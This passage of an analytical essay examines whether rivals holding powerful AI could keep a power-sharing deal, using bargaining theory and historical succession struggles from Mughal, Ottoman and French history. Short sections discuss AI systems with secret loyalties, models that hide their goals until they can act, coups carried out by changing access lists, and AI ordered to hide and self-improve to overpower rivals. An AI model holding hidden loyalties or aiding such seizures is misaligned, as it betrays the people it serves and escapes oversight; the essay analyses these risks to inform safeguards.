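Rivals could also settle by lottery, without any payment. Powell points out that two rivals with even odds in a fight would both do better to toss a coin, which gives each the same chance of winning and destroys nothing. If the prize is worth 1, the toss is worth 0.5 to each rival beforehand, compared with 0.4 for a fight. But the loser of the toss gets nothing, so he would then do better to fight, which is still worth 0.4 to him. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves court costs only if the loser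 cannot go to court afterward.

The Mafia lotteries may have worked partly because there was always another contract. A family that lost one draw could hope to win the next, but not if it started a war. The top position in a government might come up only once in thirty years, so a losing rival might have less reason to keep the peace.

Taking turns would bring the next chance sooner, but each leader would have to hand over power. Switzerland's seven federal councillors take turns as president for a year each. This works smoothly, but the president has almost no power that the other six lack, and so has little reason to try to keep the job. The five could likewise make first place purely ceremonial, though this would frustrate members who wanted command rather than honour.

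The rivals could also create separate status rankings for different fields. A chess champion does not feel beaten by a tennis champion, and the general could rank first in military affairs while one executive ranked first in science and the other in exploration. This would give more people something to be proud of, but it would not make them equals if the general could shut down the laboratories and the executive who led in science had no similar power over the army.

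### When power shifts too fast

A bargain that suits both rivals today can still fail if one of them will soon be much stronger. Suppose the general and the executive share an output of 100 a year for 20 years. They are equally strong now, and a fight would destroy a fifth of all later output. Fighting immediately is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 800 to the general.

The executive expects a new AI system in a year that will raise her chance of winning to 90%. From then on, she could get 72 a year on average by fighting (0.9 × 0.8 × 100), so she would have no reason to keep a promise that leaves her with less. The most she can credibly offer the general is all 100 in the first year and 28 in each of the next 19, a total of 632. So he attacks now, although both would have preferred to share the full 2,000.

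If her chance instead rises by five percentage points a year for eight years, she can give him most of the output while she is still weak. She can offer him up to 1,100 in total without ever having a reason to break her word. The same change in power is harmless when it is slow enough for the rising side to compensate the other side along the way.

Powell derives a rule for when patient rivals fight. Suppose a fight would destroy a share d of everything at stake, and one side's chance of winning will jump from p to p + Δ. If the declining side fights before the jump, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, it gets at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). It does better by fighting before the jump when Δ is greater than d/(1 − d).

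If a fight would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a jump of more than 25 percentage points prevents any bargain. If it would destroy a tenth, 11 points are enough, and if it would destroy half, no jump is large enough. Deals are therefore most fragile when one rival can remove another without destroying much. An executive who could take control by changing an access list would destroy almost nothing, so even a small advantage might be worth using. Such a seizure would at least put outsiders in less danger than a war would.

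A concession can also cause a jump in power. Powell discusses bargaining over sources of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. Rivals can usually give up such things peacefully in small pieces, but not if one piece makes a large difference. In the coalition of five, one vote can make that difference. A member who can rely on one colleague's vote still needs a third approval for every order. If she persuades another colleague to give up his vote to her, she has all three approvals and can issue any order.

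*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a model in which both sides know each other's strength, and shifts in power never lead to war if the rivals can negotiate over the sources of that power. Countries do this when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. The five could agree that every new AI system goes to all of them on the same day. The executive would give up her lead, but the general would have no reason to attack her before she got it. This seems to me the best hope for a settlement, if the others can check that she isn't using the system early.

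Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories like Powell's explain why a war starts but not how fighting solves the problem, unless one side wipes out the other. This objection is serious for countries, which usually survive their wars, but it matters less in a ruling coalition, where a winner can expel or kill the loser.

Abundance would remove another of Powell's causes of war, the cost of staying armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Rivals who could build any number of guards and sensors at negligible cost would not have to fight to escape the expense of deterrence.

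### Whether AI could enforce the deal

Bargaining also fails when rivals disagree about who would win. If the general and the executive each feel certain of victory, each demands at least 0.9 and no split satisfies both. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

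AI might let rivals learn their odds of winning without revealing their secret plans to each other. Both could enter their plans into a system they had inspected together, which would calculate the odds, show them only the result and erase the rest. But the result would be reliable only if both entered their real plans, and each would want to seem stronger than he was.

*Convergence and Compromise* predicts that superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than any person, could also make contracts "iron-clad". The five could instruct their systems to transfer command on the last day of each year, even if the outgoing leader ordered otherwise. That would remove the main obstacle to taking turns. The five could also let every member read every instruction, and divide the access codes so that no one could act alone.

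Davidson and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for governments, including military AI from several suppliers and a rule that no single person may direct enough of it to stage a coup. They argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support such protections if they don't know who would win. None of the five knows that today, since any of them could be the victim of the next coup.

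The five would still have to decide how many of them must agree to change the rules. If three were enough, any three could remove the protection against expulsion and then expel the other two. If all five had to agree, one stubborn member could block a necessary change or demand large concessions for agreeing to it.

The rivals would also have to trust whoever built the systems. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve everyone but is designed to serve one person. Such a system could pass the loyalty on to later systems it helps build. Researchers have already demonstrated AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to be hard to find, especially if the builder's technology is far ahead of the inspectors'.

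An honest executive would have this problem too. If her company built the systems, her colleagues might still wonder what they had missed even after she opened all her records. With the survival odds used earlier, a member who thinks the chance of an attack is above one in four is safer striking first, so suspicion could end the deal even if no secret loyalty existed.

A large advantage from striking first can prevent a deal even when neither rival has secrets. Suppose the general and the executive each win 70% of the time if they attack first and 30% if they attack second, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each would then need at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize to prefer a deal to attacking, but those shares add up to 1.2. If attacking first gave only a 55% chance of winning, each would need 0.45, and a deal would be possible because the shares would add up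 to 0.9.

Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been living in peace with the same weapons. But armies need days to mobilise, and someone watching may notice, whereas an AI system could lock a member out in a second. The five could reduce the danger by delaying any change to a member's access for 30 days and notifying every member of it. They would then need another way to stop a member who really was planning an attack that week.

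People who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a person who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Once AI can guarantee that a threat will be carried out, the victim can't dismiss it as a bluff. Forethought says it has not studied this problem in depth, and thinks rivals might not agree on a legal system that prevents such threats.

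Rivals could use outsiders such as the miners as hostages, even though they could do nothing to help either side win. If one of the five rulers cares about them and the others do not, a rival can threaten to cut off their food unless she gives up her vote. A ruler known to be kind would be especially easy to threaten, so she might have to hide her concern or commit in advance never to give in.

### People with no seat at the bargaining table

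A settlement among the five would spare outsiders a war, but the five would not have to give them anything else. Tomasik observes that compromises reflect what each side could win by fighting, and people who cannot fight have no claim on that basis. Rivals who had settled would also stop competing for public support, and such competition was one reason some nineteenth-century elites extended the vote.

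Rivals could even hand over outsiders as part of a settlement. Fearon notes that before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The people living on it usually went with it. If one of the five wants subjects for prestige, another could settle a quarrel with her by giving her a city.

The bargaining model also assumes that the rivals themselves suffer the harm from their fights. Fearon deliberately sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits and other people suffer the harm. If the general and the executive fight with machines in the miners' valley, each one's loss from fighting might drop from 0.1 to 0.01, and the range of acceptable splits would shrink from 0.4–0.6 to 0.49–0.51. A settlement would still exist, but the rivals could miss it more easily and would lose little if they did.

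Rivalry at home can prevent a settlement abroad as well. Powell describes a faction that starts a foreign war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose the faction in office takes 90% of the country's resources and has an even chance of losing office if there is peace. Its expected share in peace is 50%, even if the neighbour concedes everything in dispute. A war would destroy a tenth of the resources, but the country would have an 80% chance of winning, and victory would raise the faction's chance of staying in office to 90%. The faction's expected share from war is about 59% of the original resources, so it fights whatever the neighbour offers.

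Outsiders' best hope under a settlement is that the rulers care about them a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains why a little concern might be enough in a large group. If many people want to end poverty, each may prefer to spend her money on herself but would gladly agree to contribute if everyone else does.

Suppose each ruler values a unit spent on outsiders, whoever spends it, a tenth as much as a unit spent on her own projects. If five rulers each agree to give one unit, each gets back only 0.5 units' worth of value (5 × 0.1), so they refuse. With 20 rulers, each gets back 2, so they accept. In an example from Forethought, a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one, yet each is a thousand times better off if they all fund the shared one.

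This is an argument for sharing power widely, so people living under a coalition of five can take little comfort from it. It also depends on what the rulers want. Forethought acknowledges that under some plausible preferences, people would spend a fixed fraction on shared causes however many others joined in, and that under other plausible preferences, sharing power more widely would reduce this spending. It also doesn't think advanced AI would easily stop people from leaving others to pay. A ruler might even use technology to change her own values so that she no longer cared about the cause.

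Today's very rich people give away little of their income, which suggests that more wealth alone would not make the five much more generous. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5% return.

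## The case that one secure ruler is safer than several rivals

Billionaires have abundance but not security, since a competitor can ruin them and a government can jail them. Some people who write about control of AI think that a ruler who could never lose power would behave better than any billionaire or king, because he would have nobody to fear. They would rather see one person in control than several rivals.

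### Fear as a cause of cruelty

The argument starts from the view that most people wish others more good than harm. They look after their children and pets, and most give something to strangers. When powerful people have treated their subjects badly, the argument goes, it was mainly because they faced rivals. A king who lost his throne might also be killed, so he had reason to strike at anyone who threatened him. On this view, the struggle for power causes the corruption that people usually blame on power itself.

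Ignorance and greed explain much of the rest of the harm that rulers do. A Communist Party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev he would triple the region's meat production. His officials slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that they crippled production for years, and he killed himself. A ruler with obedient AI could ask it for the truth. He could also make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. He might have centuries to reconsider his mistakes. Most people would also rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

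One advocate, writing in 2026, estimates a 1–10% chance of a very bad outcome if one of the people most likely to gain such control does so, and otherwise expects good or very good results. The very bad cases include a sadist who would stay cruel however secure they were, and a decent ruler who makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it. The advocate stresses that these numbers are highly uncertain, thinks the transition could be rough, and would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

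The same advocate thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, provided its members could not gain from power struggles. Averaging their wishes would dilute the influence of a very bad member. Suppose any single ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel. Five rulers who decide by majority would then have a cruel majority only about 0.1% of the time. But if the five can fight, and a cruel member always beats the decent ones, the chance of ending up under a cruel ruler is 23%.

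So five rulers could be far safer than one or far more dangerous, depending on whether they can keep a deal. The 0.1% figure is also too optimistic if people who seize power together tend to have similar characters.

### Why rivals might attack first

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online post, explains why such a deal might fail. It describes a growing number of people who each control obedient AI that can improve itself. One of them could order his AI to hide, build its own factories and keep improving until it could overpower the rest. Whoever does this first probably wins, and the losers get no later chance to retaliate. They might all prefer peace, but none of them can safely wait.

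The author expects the most ruthless person to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass killing. One commenter objects that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning person could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The author agrees this is possible, but fears that well-meaning people would wait until acting required far more bloodshed.

The author also thinks a handful of governments with such AI could survive for some time, as nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely. The danger from rivals recurs, while people take the risk of a bad secure ruler only once. If rivals have a 1% chance of a catastrophic war in each decade, the total risk reaches 5% after about fifty years and 40% after five hundred. If a single ruler has a 5% chance of being terrible, rivals would be safer over periods of up to about fifty years, and a single ruler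 would be safer over longer ones.

### The bandit who settles down

An older argument for a secure ruler holds even if he is unkind. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), begins with the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but defeated a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

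Olson explains this by what each kind of thief gains from restraint. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would get whatever he left. A *stationary bandit*, who has a monopoly on theft in one place, earns more if people keep producing, so he takes only part of their output and protects them from other thieves. If he collects a third of any increase in national income and his subjects keep the rest, he will pay for a road as long as each pound he spends raises income by at least three pounds.

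The ruler also has to expect to stay in power. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last thirty years gains more by taxing it, but one who expects to fall within a year gains more by seizing it. Olson concludes that subjects have had good reason to be sincere when they say "long live the king".

This supports the claim that secure rulers govern better, but Olson did not think a single ruler was best. A stationary bandit still sets taxes at the rate that brings him the most revenue. In Olson's theory, democracy emerges when several leaders are too evenly matched for any of them to defeat the others and cannot each rule a separate territory. They then share power and accept independent courts, as Olson thought happened in England in 1689. People who expect the first AI attack to succeed predict that such a stalemate would not last.

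Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether dictators behave like profit-seeking bandits. Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. A ruler with a lot to lose may also resist making his subjects richer and freer, for fear they will overthrow him.

AI would weaken Olson's argument even for a ruler who cared only about revenue. If machines produced everything, healthy and educated subjects would add nothing to his income, so he would gain nothing by paying for their schools or hospitals. He would have no economic reason to exploit them either. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile.

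### Who the ruler would be

Critics of the secure-ruler argument point to Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians and personally owned the Congo until 1908. He treated the Belgians, who had a constitution and a parliament, fairly well. In the Congo, his agents used murder and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. Because the same man ruled both countries, his character cannot explain the difference. The critics attribute it to how much power he had over each population.

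Defenders answer that Leopold wanted money from rubber, and a ruler with abundant goods would not need the money. That is a fair reply about the Congo, but rulers can mistreat people for reasons other than greed. A ruler might force his religion on everyone, or decide he would prefer a different population. Even a ruler who was mostly kind could control who has children, as people do with dogs.

A sole ruler might also want admiration. Many people who are rich and physically safe today still worry about what others think of them. He would have no rival to beat, but he could still treat his subjects as a resource by demanding their praise. His demands could be as mild as an annual festival in his honour or as severe as imprisoning anyone who mocked it.

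Honest advice helps only a ruler who will listen. In 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised Mao's Great Leap Forward while it was causing a famine. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and tens of millions of people died. Defenders of a single secure ruler could say that Mao saw Peng as a threat, and that a secure ruler would have taken the criticism better. But some rulers just dislike contradiction, and they could order their AIs to flatter them.

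Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, expects people who seize power to be more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He also worries that sadism or a desire for revenge could make them cruel even when cruelty has no practical use. But he accepts part of the case for security, which is that someone who already leads the world and has everything he needs has less reason to harm people, and so might behave better once his power is safe.

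This selection can have a large effect. The advocate who gave the 1–10% estimate thinks that fewer than 1% of people are malevolent, but that the share is higher among people in power. If 1% of people are malevolent, and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to gain sole control, the chance that the ruler is malevolent is about 9%. If each is fifty times as likely, the chance is about 34%. Nobody has measured that multiple for a seizure of power with AI, so the top of the 1–10% range could be far too low.

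### Dictatorships with one dominant ruler

Research on personalist rule gives some evidence of how people fare when nobody can restrain the leader. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) measured personalism on a scale instead of sorting regimes into two groups. They found that repression increases as power becomes more concentrated in the leader's hands.

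*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth is closer to what Olson's theory predicts.

| Type of regime | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.4% |
| Dictatorship with strong institutions | 2.31% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 1.37% |

A gap of one percentage point in annual growth would leave the faster-growing country 64% richer after fifty years. But when Blattman and colleagues adjust for differences between countries and for their earlier incomes, only two of their six measures of personalism are clearly associated with slower growth. By those two measures, a change from democracy to personalist rule goes with a fall in GDP of about 1% in the first year.

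Economies have grown poorly under personalist dictatorships, which suggests that owning a whole country is not enough to make a ruler look after it. One explanation Blattman and colleagues offer, taken from Olson, is that rulers who expect shorter reigns have more reason to seize property. The growth figures therefore count against sole rule as it has existed, but not against Olson's claim about rulers who feel secure.

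The figures also can't show whether one ruler is better than five, because Blattman and colleagues count a country as personalist if either one person or a small elite holds power. Researchers often disagree about which regimes are personalist. For example, only some of the measures count Mao's rule. This disagreement may partly explain why Blattman and colleagues, unlike Frantz and colleagues, say personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than others.

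A sole ruler of one country would end the rivalry at home but could still fight rulers abroad. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account for his foreign policy. Civilian insiders are more sceptical of military force than the officers who dominate juntas. Neither group can effectively hold a personalist ruler to account. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004) cites earlier research in which personalist dictatorships tended to be more prone to conflict than other dictatorships, while single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful. If several countries had powerful AI, people outside the ruling coalition could therefore avoid a civil war but still die in a war with another country.

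### What insecure dictators can tell us

All these dictators could still lose power, so defenders of the secure-ruler argument can blame their behaviour on fear. Existing research offers a partial test of this explanation. Grundholm (2020), in *Taking it personal?*, notes that researchers have linked personalisation to fewer coups. If fear of colleagues were the main cause of repression, leaders should have repressed less as they became safer from coups, but Frantz and colleagues found that repression rose as power became more personal.

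This check is far from decisive. A leader with fewer allies may have more to fear from the public, and he may have used repression to concentrate his power. Stalin remained cruel even after the purges of the 1930s left his colleagues unable to remove him. He deported the entire Chechen people in 1944, and the Soviet authorities executed several senior party leaders from Leningrad in 1950. He was much safer than most dictators, but he was not safe from foreign armies, and he does not seem to have felt safe from his colleagues.

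We can therefore learn little from past dictators about how a ruler would behave after a century of complete safety, but more about how he would reach that position. One of the five would have to defeat or outmanoeuvre the other four to become secure, and until then he would have the same fears as earlier dictators and better weapons. Anyone who wants a secure ruler has to count the harm done in that struggle, as well as its effect on who wins.

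### Courtiers and heirs

A ruler may never be as secure as the argument requires. Obedient AI could replace the guards and ministers who might betray him, but he would probably still have relatives, friends and a few deputies. If he developed dementia, someone would have to decide whether the AI should go on obeying him, and whoever had that authority could also use it to depose him. If nobody had it, everyone would live under orders that the ruler himself no longer understood.

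Succession causes a similar problem. Olson points out that an absolute ruler cannot give anyone else the power to install his successor, because they could use it to replace him while he is alive. He can choose an heir himself, but then the heir gains from his death. If he chooses nobody, his relatives and deputies have reason to prepare for a fight.

Better medicine could postpone this fight for centuries, but it would also prolong the rule of a bad ruler. Without it, every succession brings a new risk of a bad ruler. If each new ruler has a 5% chance of being terrible and reigns for fifty years, the chance of at least one terrible ruler in five hundred years is 40%, the same as the chance of a catastrophic war among rivals in the earlier example.

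## What succession struggles and court factions did to subjects

Mughal princes and French dukes came about as close to abundance as anyone before the twentieth century. The Mughal emperor Shah Jahan made each of his four sons a governor, and none of them was likely to run short of jewels, horses or servants. They still fought each other to the death. Their rivalry is an imperfect test of conflict amid abundance, because a province's revenue also paid for soldiers, so a prince could want more of it for reasons other than comfort. Still, rivalries that ruined whole districts can be compared with others that produced little worse than quarrels over who could sit on a stool.

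### Four brothers with armies

Shah Jahan fell ill in September 1657. He favoured his eldest son, Dara Shikoh, but the Mughals had no rule that the eldest inherited the throne. Each son could raise his own army, and according to a Persian saying, a prince could expect either the throne or the coffin. The emperor recovered, but by then his sons had begun to fight.

Two of the brothers, Aurangzeb and Murad, agreed to divide the empire and marched north together. In April 1658 they beat an imperial army at Dharmat, where at least 6,000 Rajput soldiers died on the losing side. In May they beat Dara near Agra, in a battle with 50,000 to 60,000 men on each side. Aurangzeb no longer needed Murad and imprisoned him within weeks. He also locked up their father, defeated the fourth brother, Shuja, in January 1659, and had Dara executed that August and Murad in 1661. This was a clear case of the commitment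 problem, since nobody could enforce Aurangzeb's written promise to Murad.

The armies crossed much of northern India during a drought, and grain became expensive. Aurangzeb abolished the tolls on grain in 1659 to bring prices down, but many local officials kept collecting them. Ordinary people had little influence on the outcome. When Aurangzeb's men paraded the captured Dara through the streets of Delhi, François Bernier, a French doctor then in the city, saw people weeping everywhere, but nobody drew a sword to defend him.

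The historian Munis Faruqui views the rivalry more favorably in *The Princes of the Mughal Empire* (2012). Every prince knew he might one day need an army, so he spent years recruiting followers, often among groups the court had neglected, and this tied them to the empire. Competition therefore gave some outsiders a patron, at least if they could fight or lend money. But when Aurangzeb died in 1707, his three surviving sons fought until only one was alive, and another war followed that son's death in 1712. The empire broke up over the next few decades.

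### How the Ottomans moved the fight indoors

Ottoman princes also governed provinces at first, and a sultan's death or capture could start a war. After Timur captured Bayezid I in 1402, Bayezid's sons fought over the empire for eleven years. Sultans had already killed brothers before the late fifteenth century, when a law code of Mehmed II made it legal for whichever son gained the throne to do so for the sake of public order. The law was a brutal response to elite overproduction within one family, meant to save thousands of subjects' lives by killing a few princes.

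The Ottoman practice of killing a new sultan's brothers did not stop wars of succession, because a prince who expected his brother to strangle him had a strong reason to fight first. When Mehmed II died in 1481, his son Cem fought Bayezid II for the throne, lost, and fled abroad. The pope eventually held Cem in custody, and Bayezid paid to keep him there. Princes fought again in 1511–13 and in 1559.

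Later sultans sent only their eldest son to govern a province, so the younger ones had no troops. The killing was as ruthless as ever, but it took place inside the palace. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had 19 brothers killed, some of them small children, and no civil war between princes followed.

In 1617 the Ottoman throne passed to a dead sultan's brother for the first time in centuries, and succession by the eldest male gradually became normal. Princes now lived under guard in a part of the palace later known as the *kafes*, or cage. Some sultans still killed their brothers, but most princes survived. Süleyman II had spent about forty years in confinement when he took the throne in 1687.

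Once princes were confined to the cage, they could no longer raise armies, so their chances of taking the throne depended on people who could release them, including their mothers, the viziers, senior clerics and the janissaries, the infantry based in the capital. Nine men came to the throne between 1617 and 1703, and rebels or palace factions deposed six of them. Each new sultan owed the soldiers a bonus, and the treasury had to pay it four times between 1617 and 1623.

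Princes no longer fought each other across the provinces, but the provinces were not peaceful. After janissaries killed Osman II in 1622, the governor of Erzurum rebelled in his name and hunted down janissaries across Anatolia. Even larger revolts had devastated Anatolia around 1600, just as princes stopped governing provinces. Historians usually blame those revolts on taxes, drought, long wars and unemployed soldiers, so they are not evidence that confining princes made things worse, but they do show how much violence could remain after princes stopped fighting.

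The depositions may also have had a benefit. Baki Tezcan argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that they limited the sultan's power. By then many janissaries had taken up trades in the city, so their revolts gave a wider group some say over who ruled.

### Letting the eldest son inherit

A named heir gains from the ruler's death. But if a ruler names nobody, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they don't know who will reward them after he dies. Elizabeth I of England refused to name a successor partly because, as she told the Scottish ambassador, her people always had their eyes on the person next in line.

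Gordon Tullock suggested that *primogeniture*, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and a son is young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this in *Delivering Stability* on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, in which powerful men chose a king, usually from the royal family, and with seniority, in which the throne passed to the king's next brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if rivals at home murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

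| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in a reign, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75% lower risk of being deposed than an elected one. The difference was still 63% after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Because it may be that only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared monarchs within each of the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The risk was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison removes lasting differences between states, but a state could still have changed its rule just as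 its kings were growing stronger.

Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had lasted a year. This favours every rule they studied, because it excludes laws that failed immediately. They got similar results when they used long periods of actual father-to-son succession instead of the law.

Civil wars are a better measure of harm to subjects than depositions, which may make no difference to a peasant. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, describes a later study by the same two researchers that covers 28 states over 800 years. The study relies on monarchs who died naturally, because natural deaths happen more or less by chance, whereas a king's murder may be a sign that civil war was already coming. It found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war,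 but far less so where the throne was hereditary.

Subjects under primogeniture also went through fewer successions. Based on the average reigns in the table, there would be about five in a century, compared with eight under election and eleven under seniority.

With Jørgen Møller, Kokkonen and Sundell extended the work in *The Politics of Succession* (2022). According to a review by the historian Jonathan Lyon (*23.10.04, Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*, 2023), the book uses data on more than 700 rulers in 27 states, along with the dates of their wars and parliaments. It again links primogeniture to fewer depositions and fewer civil wars at successions.

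It also finds that royal relatives tended to support the king when the eldest son's claim was beyond doubt. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) likewise found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* that European monarchs with more relatives were less likely to be deposed. An Ottoman sultan's brothers were his most dangerous rivals, but a French king's brother came after all the king's sons in the line of succession and had less to gain from a coup. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, attribute part of this difference to marriage. The Church allowed a king only one wife at a time, which limited the number of heirs, while a sultan could have sons by several women, each with reason to promote her own son.

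Lyon notes that China was one of the most stable states in history, although it did not practise primogeniture. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, compared over 1,000 monarchs and found that Chinese emperors stayed in power longer than European kings. He attributes this to marriage customs that gave them sons more reliably. Dincecco, in *New Perspectives on State Formation*, points out that China had its own practice of father-to-son succession. Stability probably depended on people being able to predict the heir, and European primogeniture was one way to achieve that. Lyon also objects that the book favours places that grew into modern states and does not count the Holy Roman Empire as a functioning state after 1356.

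### What a clear heir could not fix

If a king had no son, it could be unclear who should succeed him. Acharya and Lee (2019), in *Path Dependence in European Development*, used differences in the supply of male heirs to study the long-term effects of disputed successions. Whether a medieval king had surviving sons was largely luck, so regions whose kings lacked male heirs should otherwise resemble regions whose kings had plenty. Acharya and Lee found that regions with plenty of heirs had fewer internal wars and coups, denser towns in every century from 1300 to 1800, and higher incomes today. The number of illegitimate sons, who could not inherit, did not predict modern incomes, which suggests that the income difference does not simply reflect healthier or richer dynasties having more sons.

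Their main example is Paris, which had a single dynasty for more than three centuries, while Naples began richer and fell behind after a series of succession wars. medieval.eu's *Lack of Medieval Male Heirs has Modern Impact* adds Portugal, where a king died without a son in 1578 and Spain then ruled the country for sixty years. Opalo, in *Elite Political Stability and Development*, accepts the argument about medieval states but thinks the link to incomes in 2007–2009 needs a stronger justification. That seems right, since much else happened to Naples in between. The finding on wars and coups does not depend on the link to modern incomes.

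A clear heir could also be a bad ruler, because hereditary succession took no account of ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer found in *History's Masters* that European states did better under more able monarchs.

A new king could also be a child, like Henry III of England, who was nine when he came to the throne in 1216. Oxford University Press' *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how his regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war against supporters of a French prince, and how the regency repeatedly reconfirmed Magna Carta to win support.

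Those concessions fit the claim that divided rulers treat other people better, although barons gained more from them than peasants did. Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell found that European parliaments were more likely to meet around a succession, and that this pattern weakened as primogeniture spread. According to Dincecco, they believe smooth successions hindered power-sharing in China. Clear succession rules therefore spared subjects some wars but gave rulers fewer reasons to bargain.

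### The Fronde

Primogeniture produced an undisputed succession in France in 1643, when Louis XIII died and his elder son, aged four, became Louis XIV. The boy's mother, Anne of Austria, governed for him with her chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, while a long war with Spain pushed taxes up.

In 1648 the judges of the Parlement of Paris, the most important law court in France, resisted new taxes. With judges from other courts, they demanded a one-quarter cut in the *taille*, the main direct tax on commoners, and a rule that nobody be jailed for more than a day without being questioned. They were also defending their own salaries and the value of their offices, which the government was threatening. When the regent, Anne of Austria, had a popular judge arrested, Parisians built barricades. In October the crown conceded most of what the judges wanted, so the split between the crown and its judges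 had so far done ordinary taxpayers some good.

Then the princes joined in. The Prince de Condé, the king's cousin and one of his best generals, was among the richest men in France. He besieged Paris for the crown and then expected to dominate the government. Mazarin imprisoned him for a year. After his release, Condé raised an army in the south-west and allied himself with Spain, France's enemy.

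By 1652 several armies were living off the countryside around Paris. One belonged to the Duke of Lorraine, who had lost his duchy and hired out his troops. Soldiers took grain and livestock, villagers fled to the city, and hunger and disease followed. In some villages south of Paris, people died at several times the normal rate. Most of this harm was incidental, since nobody was fighting over the villagers or wanted their support.

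The Parisians were more useful to the factions, which used them for their own ends. In July, Condé's soldiers and an angry crowd attacked the town hall to force the city's leaders to take his side, and killed many of the people inside. Condé then lost support, and the crown won. It soon sent royal officials back to the provinces, where the judges had forced it to withdraw them, and most of its other concessions of 1648 did not last.

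Kokkonen and Sundell's count of depositions would leave all of this out. Louis XIV died of natural causes in 1715 after 72 years on the throne, so he counts as a success for primogeniture. A count of wars at succession might also leave out the Fronde, which began five years after he became king.

### Competing for the king's attention

Condé received a pardon in 1659 and later commanded the king's armies. In 1671 he competed for Louis's favour by entertaining the whole court at his château in Chantilly. The only well-known death was that of his steward, Vatel, who killed himself when the fish seemed to be late.

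The sociologist Norbert Elias tried to explain this change in *The Court Society* (1969). Louis moved his court to Versailles permanently in 1682, and high rank there consisted largely of small privileges. A duchess could sit on a stool in the queen's presence while other women stood. A nobleman might hold the king's candle at bedtime. These honours cost Louis almost nothing, but courtiers watched them closely because they showed who was rising and who was falling. Courtiers also had to spend heavily on clothes, servants and houses to live up to their rank, which left many dependent on royal pensions.

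Louis XIV kept any one group from becoming too strong. He excluded princes from his inner council and relied on ministers from newer families, who owed their position to him. He balanced two of those families, the Colberts and the Le Telliers, against each other. He also raised his illegitimate sons above the dukes. The Duke of Saint-Simon, who never forgave this, described three court factions in 1709, centered on the king's wife, son and grandson. No faction could win outright while Louis could still promote someone from another.

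Elias thought a king was strongest when nobles and wealthy officials were evenly matched and feared each other more than they feared him. The coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin suggests that balance would not be enough. Suppose the nobles and the officials each have power 4 and the king has 5. Together they can remove him, and since neither can then defeat the other, they have no reason not to. Princes and judges did briefly combine against the crown during the Fronde. If the king's power is 9, they cannot remove him. On this view, Louis could safely play his courtiers off against each other because he already had the strongest army.

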